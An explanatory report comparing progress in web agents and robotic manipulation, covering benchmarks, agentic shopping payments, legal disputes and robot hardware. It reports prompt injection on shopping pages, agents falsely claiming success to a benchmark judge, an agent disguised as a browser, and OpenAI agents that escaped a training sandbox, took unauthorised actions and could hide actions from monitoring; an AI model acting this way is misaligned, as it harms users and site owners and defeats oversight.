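Later scores fit METR's estimate of the growth rate. If every task in OSWorld-Verified took the same time and b were 0.6, the rise from 43.9 to 86.0 percent would mean the time horizon doubled 3.4 times in twelve months, or once every three and a half months. This check is rough because the tasks vary in length and nobody has measured b for this benchmark.

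METR's own estimates for computer use are also noisy. It had only an overall score for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as for software tasks, then calculated the time horizon that would produce that score. It took the human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them for the tasks that people failed. METR warns that this method can be far off when a model's horizon is much longer or shorter than the typical task.

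*OSWorld 2.0* casts more doubt on the formula. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11 percent were easy for agents and 44 percent were hard, often because they involved moving screens or checking images and video. Even on tasks shorter than 45 minutes, the best success rate in the comparison was well below 50 percent, so the results don't show a task length at which any of those models succeeds half the time. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partly to computer use.

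METR's comparison also includes one physical skill, driving. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly than the other systems, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR took reports of how far the cars travelled before the driver had to take over and converted the distances into driving time. The slow progress fits the expectation that physical skills advance more slowly, but it is weak evidence about robot hands because it covers only one company's cars, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

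METR's sources include RLBench, a set of simulated robotic manipulation tasks, but the study discusses no result from it. The study also has no data from physical robots handling objects, so it can't show how much faster web agents are improving than robotic manipulation.

### Do benchmarks flatter agents?

By early 2025, developers were claiming success rates near 90 percent on WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged each attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3 percent. The other four scored between 28 and 31 percent. One of them was Browser Use, whose developers had claimed nearly 90 percent on WebVoyager.

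WebVoyager was easy for reasons that had little to do with using websites. Its tasks cover only 15 sites, and a search engine can find the answers to many of them. Xue and colleagues built a simple program that searched Google, opened one result and looked for the answer. It solved 51 percent of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22 percent of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark failed tasks as successful when agents falsely reported success.

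The same difference shows up in newer agents such as MolmoWeb, whose score on Online-Mind2Web was less than half its score on WebVoyager. The six agents' average success rate fell by 32 points from easy to medium tasks, and by another 15 from medium to hard ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, which would include setting the wrong price limit for a kettle.

Even Online-Mind2Web is easier than the real web in one respect, because Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against automated visitors. Such sites are a common cause of failure in practice. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than the work they represent because their tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, so developers can train agents on similar ones.

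*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) independently tested newer models, but they scored lower than Operator had. The best result on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3 percent, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0 percent in another harness, and its run cost more than nine times as much as GPT-5's. The tests didn't include Operator, so the lower scores don't show that agents got worse.

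The scoring programs, on the other hand, often underrate agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged the attempts, and people reviewed every disagreement and a sample of the other cases. About 15 percent of the benchmarks' verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its answer or method. In the rest, the task was impossible or the test environment had failed. For instance, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

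The errors were more common on WebArena (22 percent of the failures) and OSWorld (17.5 percent). Dong and colleagues found none on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, but they checked only 24 attempts there. Because they reviewed only failures, they couldn't detect attempts that were wrongly scored as successes.

In another comparison, Xue and colleagues found that WebArena's scoring rules make mistakes in both directions. Claude 3.7 succeeded on 55.1 percent of a sample of tasks according to human judges, but on only 30.8 percent according to the rules. Across the agents in the study, human judges also rejected about a fifth of the attempts that the rules had accepted.

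The choice of tasks seems to matter more than these scoring errors. If 15 percent of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web were really successes, its score would rise from 61 to about 67 percent, still far below the claims of nearly 90 percent. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of a smaller version of WebArena, recommends publishing the original score, the corrected score and the correction rules together, so readers can see how much the corrections matter.

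Impossible tasks in a benchmark will matter more as agents improve. If 2 percent of the tasks are impossible, they account for one in thirty of an agent's failures when it fails 60 percent of all tasks, and one in seven when it fails 14 percent.

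## Buying things online: from ability to everyday use

An agent that can fill a basket may still be unable to buy what is in it. Shops in benchmarks accept any correct order, but real shops also require the customer's identity and payment details, and their fraud checks may reject a correct order. Making an agent better at navigating websites doesn't solve these problems.

### What an order needs besides clicks

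In the twelve-step kettle order, the shop already had the user's address and card. If she has never used the shop, the agent needs an account and password there. It also needs a way to pay and her agreement to this purchase or to purchases of this kind. After clicking "Place order", it has to check that the shop accepted the order, because the bank may have declined the payment. If the wrong kettle arrives, somebody has to return it and bear the cost.

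A program usually has to go through a shop's checkout page rather than send an order directly to the shop's computers. Jiang and colleagues point out that websites' public interfaces for programs often cover searching and looking up information, but not the steps that complete a task. Changing a delivery address, for instance, may depend on a basket that exists only in the current browser session.

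OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, clicked through websites in its own browser and handed control back to the user when it needed a login or card details. This kept the user's card number from the model, but the user had to be available to pay.

### Paying inside the chat

In September 2025, OpenAI tried to remove the shop's checkout page with Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, one item at a time (*Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). More than a million merchants on Shopify, a company that runs online shops for other businesses, were to follow.

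The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT then sent them to the merchant using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard format OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order, took the payment, and handled delivery and returns as usual. The payment token, a substitute for the card details, worked only for a specific amount and merchant. Because checkout was a typed action, the model didn't have to click through a page.

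Instant Checkout lasted about six months in its original form. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts. OpenAI kept the protocol so that shops could send information about their products and promotions, and Target, Best Buy and other large retailers had already joined for that purpose. Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT that uses Walmart's own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments.

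Few merchants had taken up the original idea. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president told investors in early March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. OpenAI had advertised that merchants already using Stripe could enable these payments with as little as one line of code, so programming probably wasn't the main obstacle. Walmart's choice suggests that some retailers wanted to keep control of the checkout and the customer's account.

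Customers may also have had little interest. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), less than 1 percent of uses of the buy button led to a sale, against an industry average of 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI's announcement gives no such figure, and the comparison may be unfair, because people asking a chatbot about a product may be less ready to buy than people visiting a shop that sells it.

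Instant Checkout never required a model to operate a website, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about web agents' ability. It does show that a payment system can work and still not come into everyday use.

### An agent with a substitute card number

OpenAI next returned to the shop's own checkout with dots, personal agents launched in September 2026 that each have a browser on a separate cloud computer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra and sign in to websites with saved passwords that are hidden from the model.

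At first, shopping with a dot could stop before payment. In an example from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, the dot fills dinner baskets at several delivery services, adds estimated taxes and a tip, and sends the user the totals so she can choose.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) added payment on November 13, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the process in detail. For the kettle, it would go like this:

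1. The user adds a card once.
2. The dot fills the basket and shows her the items, the total and the card.
3. She approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the system records what she approved.
4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the token through its ordinary checkout, and the charge appears on her real card.

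Even then, the order may not have gone through. The user still needs the shop's confirmation, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026).

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | September 2025 | November 2026 |
| Where payment happens | In the chat | At the shop's own checkout |
| What the shop must do | Connect its systems to the protocol | Let agents through its firewall and fraud checks |
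| What the user approves | Order, delivery and payment details | Items, total and card, with a security check |
| Who handles returns | The shop | The shop |

The Wallet was at first open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to US Plus subscribers on December 2. The dots became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on the same day, so many people outside the US now have an agent that can fill a basket but can't use the Wallet to pay for it.

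It is hard to tell from the published figures how much people buy through web agents. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom research products with it. The Indian Express cites an estimate that Muse, a rival agent from Meta, was downloaded 2.8 million times in two weeks. Neither figure measures completed purchases. By December 2026, ordinary customers could pay for an agent that buys things, but these figures don't show that they rely on one for their weekly shopping.

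### How a shop recognises an agent

Online shops have good reasons to block programs that try to check out, and their defences don't automatically exempt a program buying a single item. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) argues that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting, because retailers that tuned their defences against automated checkout now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones.

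In its guidance for merchants, OpenAI recommends a method called Web Bot Auth. The company running the agent digitally signs each request with a secret key, and the shop's firewall checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the shop knows which company's agent sent the request, even if the request looks nothing like one from a person's browser.

The approval record is evidence that a customer agreed to the purchase, which a valid signature doesn't show. The token provides the means to pay. The shop's fraud software may still reject the order because it looks different from orders people place. OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies and three payment companies to make their systems recognise such orders.

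The guidance also encourages shops to upload current prices and stock, and to offer functions that let agents check availability or manage a basket. Following all of this guidance would make the kettle order much easier, but a small shop may not know that its firewall is blocking customers' agents. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects some websites and payment systems to block these purchases unintentionally.

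### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, some retailers and service providers were banning agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon argued that the agent covertly accessed customers' accounts and created security risks. It also claims that Perplexity had agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, then resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

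The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes another explanation Perplexity gave for the lawsuit, that agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon. Perplexity had an obvious interest in saying this, but the incentive to block agents is real. A shop that earns money by showing advertisements may lose some of it when an agent does the browsing, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

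In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on August 4. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, the first federal appeals court to address the question, concluded that the customers who directed the agent, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

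MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on September 10. Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users while the original lawsuit continues.

When the court lifted the temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent, it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the claims behind the ban. Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court. It also doesn't have to make its site work for agents, and can still try to detect them and turn them away. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

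Signed requests let a shop admit the agents it trusts, but they also make agents that sign easier to refuse. If shops mostly use signatures to refuse agents, developers will have a reason to make their agents look like people, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing.

### Getting the right kettle

An agent with access and a working card can still buy the wrong thing, for example by setting a price filter wrongly. Comparing several shops is probably harder than using one. Jiang and colleagues cite results from WebArena, where CUGA, a leading agent from IBM, completed 61.7 percent of all tasks but only 35.4 percent of those involving more than one site, although the multi-site tasks involved fewer records. To find the cheapest kettle including delivery, an agent has to carry prices and delivery charges from one shop to the next and add them correctly.

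An agent may also skip the comparison. Jiang and colleagues asked a browser agent to recommend museums and hotels for a trip to Anchorage and rank the hotels by their total distance from all the museums. The agent never calculated those totals. An agent could produce a list of kettles in the same way, and the user couldn't tell from the order whether it had compared the full prices.

An agent's ranking may also depend on something the user never asked about. When several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI considered availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the main seller and whether it offered Instant Checkout, for which merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it did not favour Instant Checkout items in its product results. These statements are compatible if Instant Checkout affected only the ranking of merchants selling the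 same product, and not the ranking of products. Even then, a merchant with the right product could rank lower because it didn't offer Instant Checkout.

The user should catch some of these mistakes on the Wallet's approval screen. She has a good chance of noticing a £46 kettle or a spare lid in the basket, but she is more likely to miss a kettle that holds one litre when she wanted 1.7, or one that arrives on Monday.

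Suppose the agent prepares the wrong order 10 percent of the time and a shopper catches half of those errors. Then 5 percent of her purchases are wrong, which just meets the estimated 95 percent standard for unsupervised use. But this use is supervised, so she has to be available for every purchase and read the details, which uses up some of the time the agent saved her.

### When the wrong thing arrives

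The fifth premise, that a user can undo most single errors online, holds better for some purchases than for others. The expected cost of an agent's mistakes per order is roughly

C = q[ρc + (1 − ρ)L]

where q is the chance that it buys the wrong thing, ρ is the chance that the user can return it, c is the cost of returning it, including her time, and L is what she loses if she can't.

For the kettle, suppose q is 5 percent, and she can return nine out of ten wrong kettles for £6 each but loses £35 on the tenth. Then C is about 45p, which may be a fair price for not having to shop. If the agent books a non-refundable £400 flight at the same error rate, C is £20, about 45 times as much.

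An error on the web can also be harder to undo than to make. Jiang and colleagues give the example of cancelling a subscription. The user may have to sign in, get through several pages meant to make her stay, and find the final confirmation. If she never notices the subscription, she pays for it every month.

But agents can also help fix problems after a purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a recently bought television, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. An agent that reliably did the same for returns would lower c, so more of its own mistakes would be acceptable.

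It is less clear who should pay for a mistake. Under the Wallet, shops remain responsible for returns, and the user's card keeps its usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. But a working one-litre kettle isn't defective, and a record shows that she approved it, so she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. The shop may have to handle a return for an error it didn't make. Under Instant Checkout, OpenAI at least refunded the shop's fee when a customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*.

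Liability will matter more if users stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories of goods and time periods. If a user authorises any kettle under £40 and the dot buys one that is too small, she will have approved the limit without seeing the kettle. The Ninth Circuit's conclusion that users "accessed" Amazon doesn't settle who pays then, because it concerns a computer-hacking law.

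### Instructions hidden in pages

An agent may also buy the wrong thing because someone has deceived it. The model receives the user's request and the web page's text in the same input, and it may not reliably keep them apart. Someone who controls part of a page can add text that resembles an instruction, perhaps where a person wouldn't see it, and the model may follow that instruction instead of the user's. Researchers call this prompt injection. On a shopping site, the aim might be to promote a product or obtain personal information.

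Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage. A dot can't reveal a card number or saved password it has never seen. The user also sees what she is buying and how much it costs before she pays. When a dot does research that nobody asked for, it can read from connected apps but can't send messages or control its browser.

The agent could still choose a worse kettle at a believable price, and the user might not notice because the approval screen would look normal. Success rates on benchmarks may also understate the problem, because a missed click happens by chance, while an attacker who finds wording that manipulates the agent can put it on many pages. Approving purchases in advance therefore has a drawback, since the user would no longer see each order before the agent pays.

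### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had trouble controlling its own agents that autumn. In September, a model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it got online through a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training its most capable models and using them with tools inside the company.

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had ended the pause and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal use of the models resumed the same day. The pause didn't prevent the launch of dots, which OpenAI announced on September 29, two days before training restarted.

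Its effect on training may last longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it considers the safeguards adequate. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the services that still connected its training systems to the outside world, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

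This limits the third premise, that agents can practise cheaply and programs can check the results. Some smaller open models have practised on live shops, but OpenAI's most capable models currently can't. They can still practise on copies of shops, but a model that practises only on copies won't encounter a real shop's firewall until somebody uses it to shop.

The incidents also give website owners a reason to be cautious. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Separately, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A shop can use a signed request to confirm that a visitor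 is OpenAI's agent, but it still has to decide whether to trust that agent.

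## How a robot handles an object, and what the hardware adds

A robot filling a kettle faces physical difficulties, not the firewalls and fraud checks that can block a web agent. It has to keep moving while it computes what to do next, and its fingers have to press hard enough to hold an object but not so hard that they break it.

### One grasp, step by step

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which developers pretrain on images and text and then train to output robot motions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Four billion belong to a version of Google's Gemma 3, which can already recognize objects such as kettles from its pretraining. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network that produces the motions.

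Suppose a two-armed robot has to pick up the kettle. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Cameras at the front of the robot and on each wrist photograph the scene. The model receives these pictures, some earlier ones, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "pick up the kettle".
2. The model outputs a "chunk" of motion, a list of target positions for the next 50 time steps. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second. Two arms with six joints each and two grippers need 14 targets per step, or 700 numbers per chunk.
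3. Controllers drive the motors towards each target in turn.
4. The fingers touch the handle, and the kettle rocks or slides a little.
5. After 15 or 25 steps, the model plans another chunk from new pictures, and the robot drops the rest of the old one.

For longer jobs, a second model breaks the work into smaller instructions, such as "open the lid". An image generator can also draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The drawing shows details that the instruction leaves out, such as where the fingers should go on the handle.

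The model starts each chunk with random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds into a plausible motion. This helps when there are several good ways to move. If some demonstrations go around the left of a jug and others around the right, the average of the two would hit the jug. Starting from random numbers lets the model generate a motion that goes around one side.

The controllers are much simpler. Ai and colleagues use a standard design, which sets the motor's effort to

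u = K(q* − q) − Dv

where q* is the target position, q is the actual position, v is the joint's speed, and K and D are constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. If a finger meets the handle before it reaches its target, q can't catch up with q*, so the motor keeps pushing. The strength of the grip therefore depends on how far past the handle's surface the target lies.

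### Moving on a deadline

A web agent picks from a short list of actions, and a click works anywhere on a button. A robot needs an exact position for every joint, and moving a finger slightly further gives a slightly different result. It also has to produce those positions on time, whereas a web page usually stays the same until the agent acts.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured the delay for π0.5, an earlier model from the same company. Computing a chunk took 76 to 97 milliseconds, depending on the method, and network communication added another 10 to 20. The controller needs a new target every 20 milliseconds, so about five steps pass before the chunk arrives. In that time, a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 2 centimetres. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a similar delay of 80 milliseconds on a high-end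 consumer graphics card, and *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a typical range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

The simplest solution is to stop the robot while the model computes, but this slows the work and makes the robot's motion differ from the demonstrations. The robot can instead carry on with the old chunk and switch when the new one arrives. But the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and switching halfway makes the arm lurch. Averaging the chunks doesn't reliably help either. When Black and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of delay, averaging made the robot shake enough to trigger its protective stop.

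They solved most of this by treating the new chunk like a photograph with a missing part. Their method keeps the steps the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, then fills in the rest so that it joins smoothly. On six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, the robot worked just as fast with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, while the version that paused got steadily slower. The new method also led to fewer mistakes.

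A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, as *FASTER* (2026) points out. Suppose a glass slips just after the cameras have taken their pictures. If the robot carries out s steps between one set of pictures and the next, each step lasts Δt, and the model takes δ to respond, then the longest wait before the robot reacts is

T = sΔt + δ

With 25 steps of 0.02 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds, T is 0.6 seconds, but a glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. With 15 steps, T is 0.4 seconds, which leaves only 0.03 seconds to move the arm.

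*DynamicVLA* (2026), which deals with moving objects, shortens the wait by starting each new computation as soon as the last one ends. The robot also skips actions whose time has passed. With the same delay, the longest wait would be about 0.2 seconds.

General-purpose models are far slower. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled eight kinds of robot directly. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the model spent about 90 percent of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at handling an object took more than an hour. That pace can work with objects that stay where they are. In a simulated kitchen where the clock kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after that point and the egg charred.

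The same tests also tried the two kinds of model together. On a set of simulated tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded 7 percent of the time and Astra alone 16 percent. When π0.5 proposed motions and Astra approved or corrected them four at a time, they succeeded 26 percent of the time. When Astra only set goals and left the motions to π0.5, they succeeded 6 percent of the time. So Astra's general knowledge helped when it could correct the motions, but checking them takes too long when a glass is slipping from the robot's grip.

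### What happens at the fingertips

Fingers can hook under a kettle's handle, but two fingers on the sides of a straight drinking glass have to hold it by friction. If each finger presses with force N, friction can support up to μN on each side, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip. To hold a glass of weight W, the fingers need

2μN ≥ W, or N ≥ W / (2μ)

An empty 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.4 when the glass is dry, each finger of a two-finger gripper has to press with at least 3.7 newtons. If water halves the coefficient, each finger has to press with at least 7.4 newtons.

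With a controller like the one above, the robot sets a position for each finger, and the force depends on that position. Suppose the rubber on each fingertip compresses by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons. To hold the wet glass, each fingertip has to move 0.74 millimetres past first contact. If the model's estimate of where each side is is off by 0.4 millimetres, the fingers may press with only 3.4 newtons, and the glass drops. An error in the other direction gives 11.4 newtons, which may be too much for a thin wine glass. These figures are only illustrative, but an error too small to see in most photographs can determine whether the grip succeeds.

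Many objects also change shape as the robot handles them. Understanding AI gives the examples of a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water, which all behave differently when a robot picks them up. A robot that has learned to squeeze a pillow firmly will crush the crisps. Cloth is harder still, because every fold changes where the robot should grip next.

A robot's hand often hides the part of the scene that matters most for the task. In one of the Astra tests, a single-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase. The camera on its wrist showed the stem but not the mouth of the vase, and the robot dropped the flower beside it. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, and then put the flower in. The model is unlikely to have copied this from demonstrations, because operators usually watch the scene directly and have no reason to move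 a camera.

Even a clear view may not show whether two things are touching. In a simulated task, Astra had to hang a mug on a peg. The handle overlapped the peg in the image, so the model treated the mug as hung, but the mug ended up on the table. Contact probably also helps explain why, on real robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug.

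### What robot hands lack

People deal with much of this by touch. Someone who holds a wet glass too loosely feels it start to slide and tightens her grip without looking. π0.7's inputs are images, joint positions and text, so it can detect a slip only from the images or the position of its fingers.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes figures from the newsletter Construction Physics to show how far robot hands lag behind human ones. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by a few nanometres. One robot hand is advertised as having 17 touch sensors, and another, from Unitree, has 94. Sensor counts are a crude measure because one sensor can record more than another, but the gap is very large.

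Robot hands are also weaker than human hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered design, can carry 4. This hardly matters for the kettle, which should weigh less than 3 kilograms with 1.7 litres of water in it. Robot hands are weak partly because their motors produce little turning force for their weight and work worse as they get smaller. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding alternatives such as artificial muscles, along with new materials that sense pressure.

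Once a hand has touch sensors, a model still has to learn what their signals mean. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) reviews two attempts to connect touch with language. UniTouch links touch readings to pictures and words, which lets a robot predict whether a grasp is stable. Octopi uses a language model to judge properties such as ripeness from how soft an object feels. But touch sensors vary between robots, so the same reading may mean a light touch on one hand and a firm grip on another.

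### Practising with a real kettle

The third premise was partly that web agents can practise cheaply. Some simple arithmetic shows how different practice is for a robot. The numbers are an illustration, and the formula is

attempts per day = copies × 1,440 / (minutes per attempt + minutes per reset)

If a robot takes two minutes to fill a kettle and a person then takes a minute to empty it and put it back, the robot can make 480 attempts in a day. A thousand copies of a browser, with two-minute attempts and instant resets, can make 720,000, which is 1,500 times as many.

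Almost all of this difference comes from the number of copies. Even with instant resets, the robot would make only 720 attempts. A company could match the browsers by buying 1,500 robots, but its staff would have to empty kettles 720,000 times a day.

480 attempts a day may be optimistic. Black and colleagues happened to run 480 attempts in their tests, which took 28 hours of robot motion, or three and a half minutes each. With a one-minute reset after each attempt, they would have taken 36 hours.

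A smaller training run looks more manageable. *OpenWebRL* used about 54,000 attempts on live websites, and ten of the illustration's robots could make that many attempts in just over eleven days. Physical Intelligence trains robots by reinforcement learning, and π0.7 learned partly from attempts its predecessors made this way. Google once ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, but Inference Magazine notes that it later closed.

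The arithmetic also leaves out supervision. In the Astra tests on real robots, an operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. It is hard to know how much supervision other projects need. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, looked at nine groups of robot-learning systems and couldn't find counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries for seven of them.

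Mistakes are also harder to recover from on a robot than on the web, where an agent that clicks the wrong filter can click it again. In simulation, Astra did much better on some tasks with ten times the usual number of steps, because it could notice mistakes and try again. On real robots, it often couldn't. A jammed plug caused a collision fault, and a gripper that touched the table while folding thin cloth triggered a protective stop.

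### Heat, falls and the price of a robot

Even successful practice strains a robot's hardware. During repeated grasps in the Astra tests, the finger joints of one hand stalled under load and heated up to 62°C, the limit the model had set for stopping. Another robot's torso overheated, which ended both of its attempts to collect flowers. According to Understanding AI, the Unitree G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes of rest. If the robot in the illustration needed as much rest, it would make between 240 and 432 attempts a day, even if it rested during the resets.

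Some hardware faults appear only after long use, and no amount of practice in software would reveal them. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, found that a few of its robots fell over when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing with each step. After thousands of steps, crouching pulled a cable loose, and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

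A robot that falls can also hurt someone. Most legged humanoids have to balance actively, so they collapse if they lose power. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers, though it plans to let the robots work near people and slow down or stop when someone approaches. 1X has made its home robot light and soft to reduce injuries, but it still excludes families with young children from its testing programme. These problems come largely from legs. A robot on wheels, or an arm bolted to a counter, will stay upright in a power cut, although it can still drop a kettle of boiling water on someone.

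Understanding AI reports that the robot has historically accounted for well under half the cost of putting it to work. On that basis, a £20,000 robot would cost its owner more than £40,000 in total. More general models may reduce the cost of setting up each new job, but each new customer who needs a robot still needs someone to build it, while a web agent's developer can serve another customer with some extra computer time. This supports the fourth premise, that nobody has to build hardware for a web agent, and it applies even to tasks that existing robot hands can do well.

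### Moving a skill to another robot

Two robots may respond differently to the same command, whereas a web agent can use the same click on every site. Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the work that remains when developers move a model, or its training data, to a robot with a different body.

Knowledge about the task carries over fairly easily between robots. Any robot can use the fact that the lid has to be open before the water runs. Motions are harder to reuse. A path recorded on a long arm may be out of reach for a short one. An instruction to move the hand slightly forward may make one robot press gently and another press hard, because their controllers respond differently. Developers have to line up the cameras with the arm, match the model's output to the controller, and adjust how the hand makes contact. They also have to make sure the robot stops safely and recovers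 after a failure. Domae and colleagues think safe stopping and recovery have received too little attention in this research.

The number of demonstrations people collect for a robot varies a lot. Domae and colleagues list 10 to 150 for adapting OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, to a new robot. Another system, Track2Act, used 400 teleoperated trajectories.

Newer models may need much less training on each new robot. Ai and colleagues tried π0.7 on a pair of industrial arms that were longer and heavier than most of those in its training data. Nobody had trained the model to fold laundry on those arms, yet it folded a shirt as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with the same robot. Astra controlled all eight kinds of robot without training on any of them. For one robot, it wrote its own description of the hardware by reading the manufacturer's documents and testing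 the sensors and controllers.

Hands with many joints seem to be harder to control without help. On a robot with five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts at a grasp. After a person wrote instructions for shaping the fingers, it succeeded in all three attempts. Six attempts can't establish much, but they fit the general pattern that the more a skill relies on fine finger control, the more it depends on the particular hand.

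### Testing the hardware by remote control

One way to find out whether hardware is the real limit is to let a person steer the robot. Let h be a person's success rate at a task with her own hands, t her success rate when she steers the robot, and a the robot's success rate on its own. Then

h − a = (h − t) + (t − a)

The first difference comes from the robot's hands, sensors and remote controls. The second comes mainly from its software.

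Understanding AI concludes that Tesla's bartending Optimus robots, which people were apparently steering, had good enough hardware for the job but not good enough software. Teleoperated training data gives similar evidence, since recordings of a robot turning a sock inside out show that its grippers can do the job, whatever the model later learned from the recordings. Current hardware can probably also fill a kettle, because the task needs little strength and the handle makes the kettle easier to grip.

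The test has some weaknesses. An operator who watches the robot directly can see things that its cameras can't, so her success doesn't prove that the robot's own sensors are good enough. She may also do worse than the hand allows if she lacks practice or the controls don't let her feel what the robot touches. When π0.7 matched experts at folding a shirt, it matched their first attempts on that robot, and they might have done better on later attempts.

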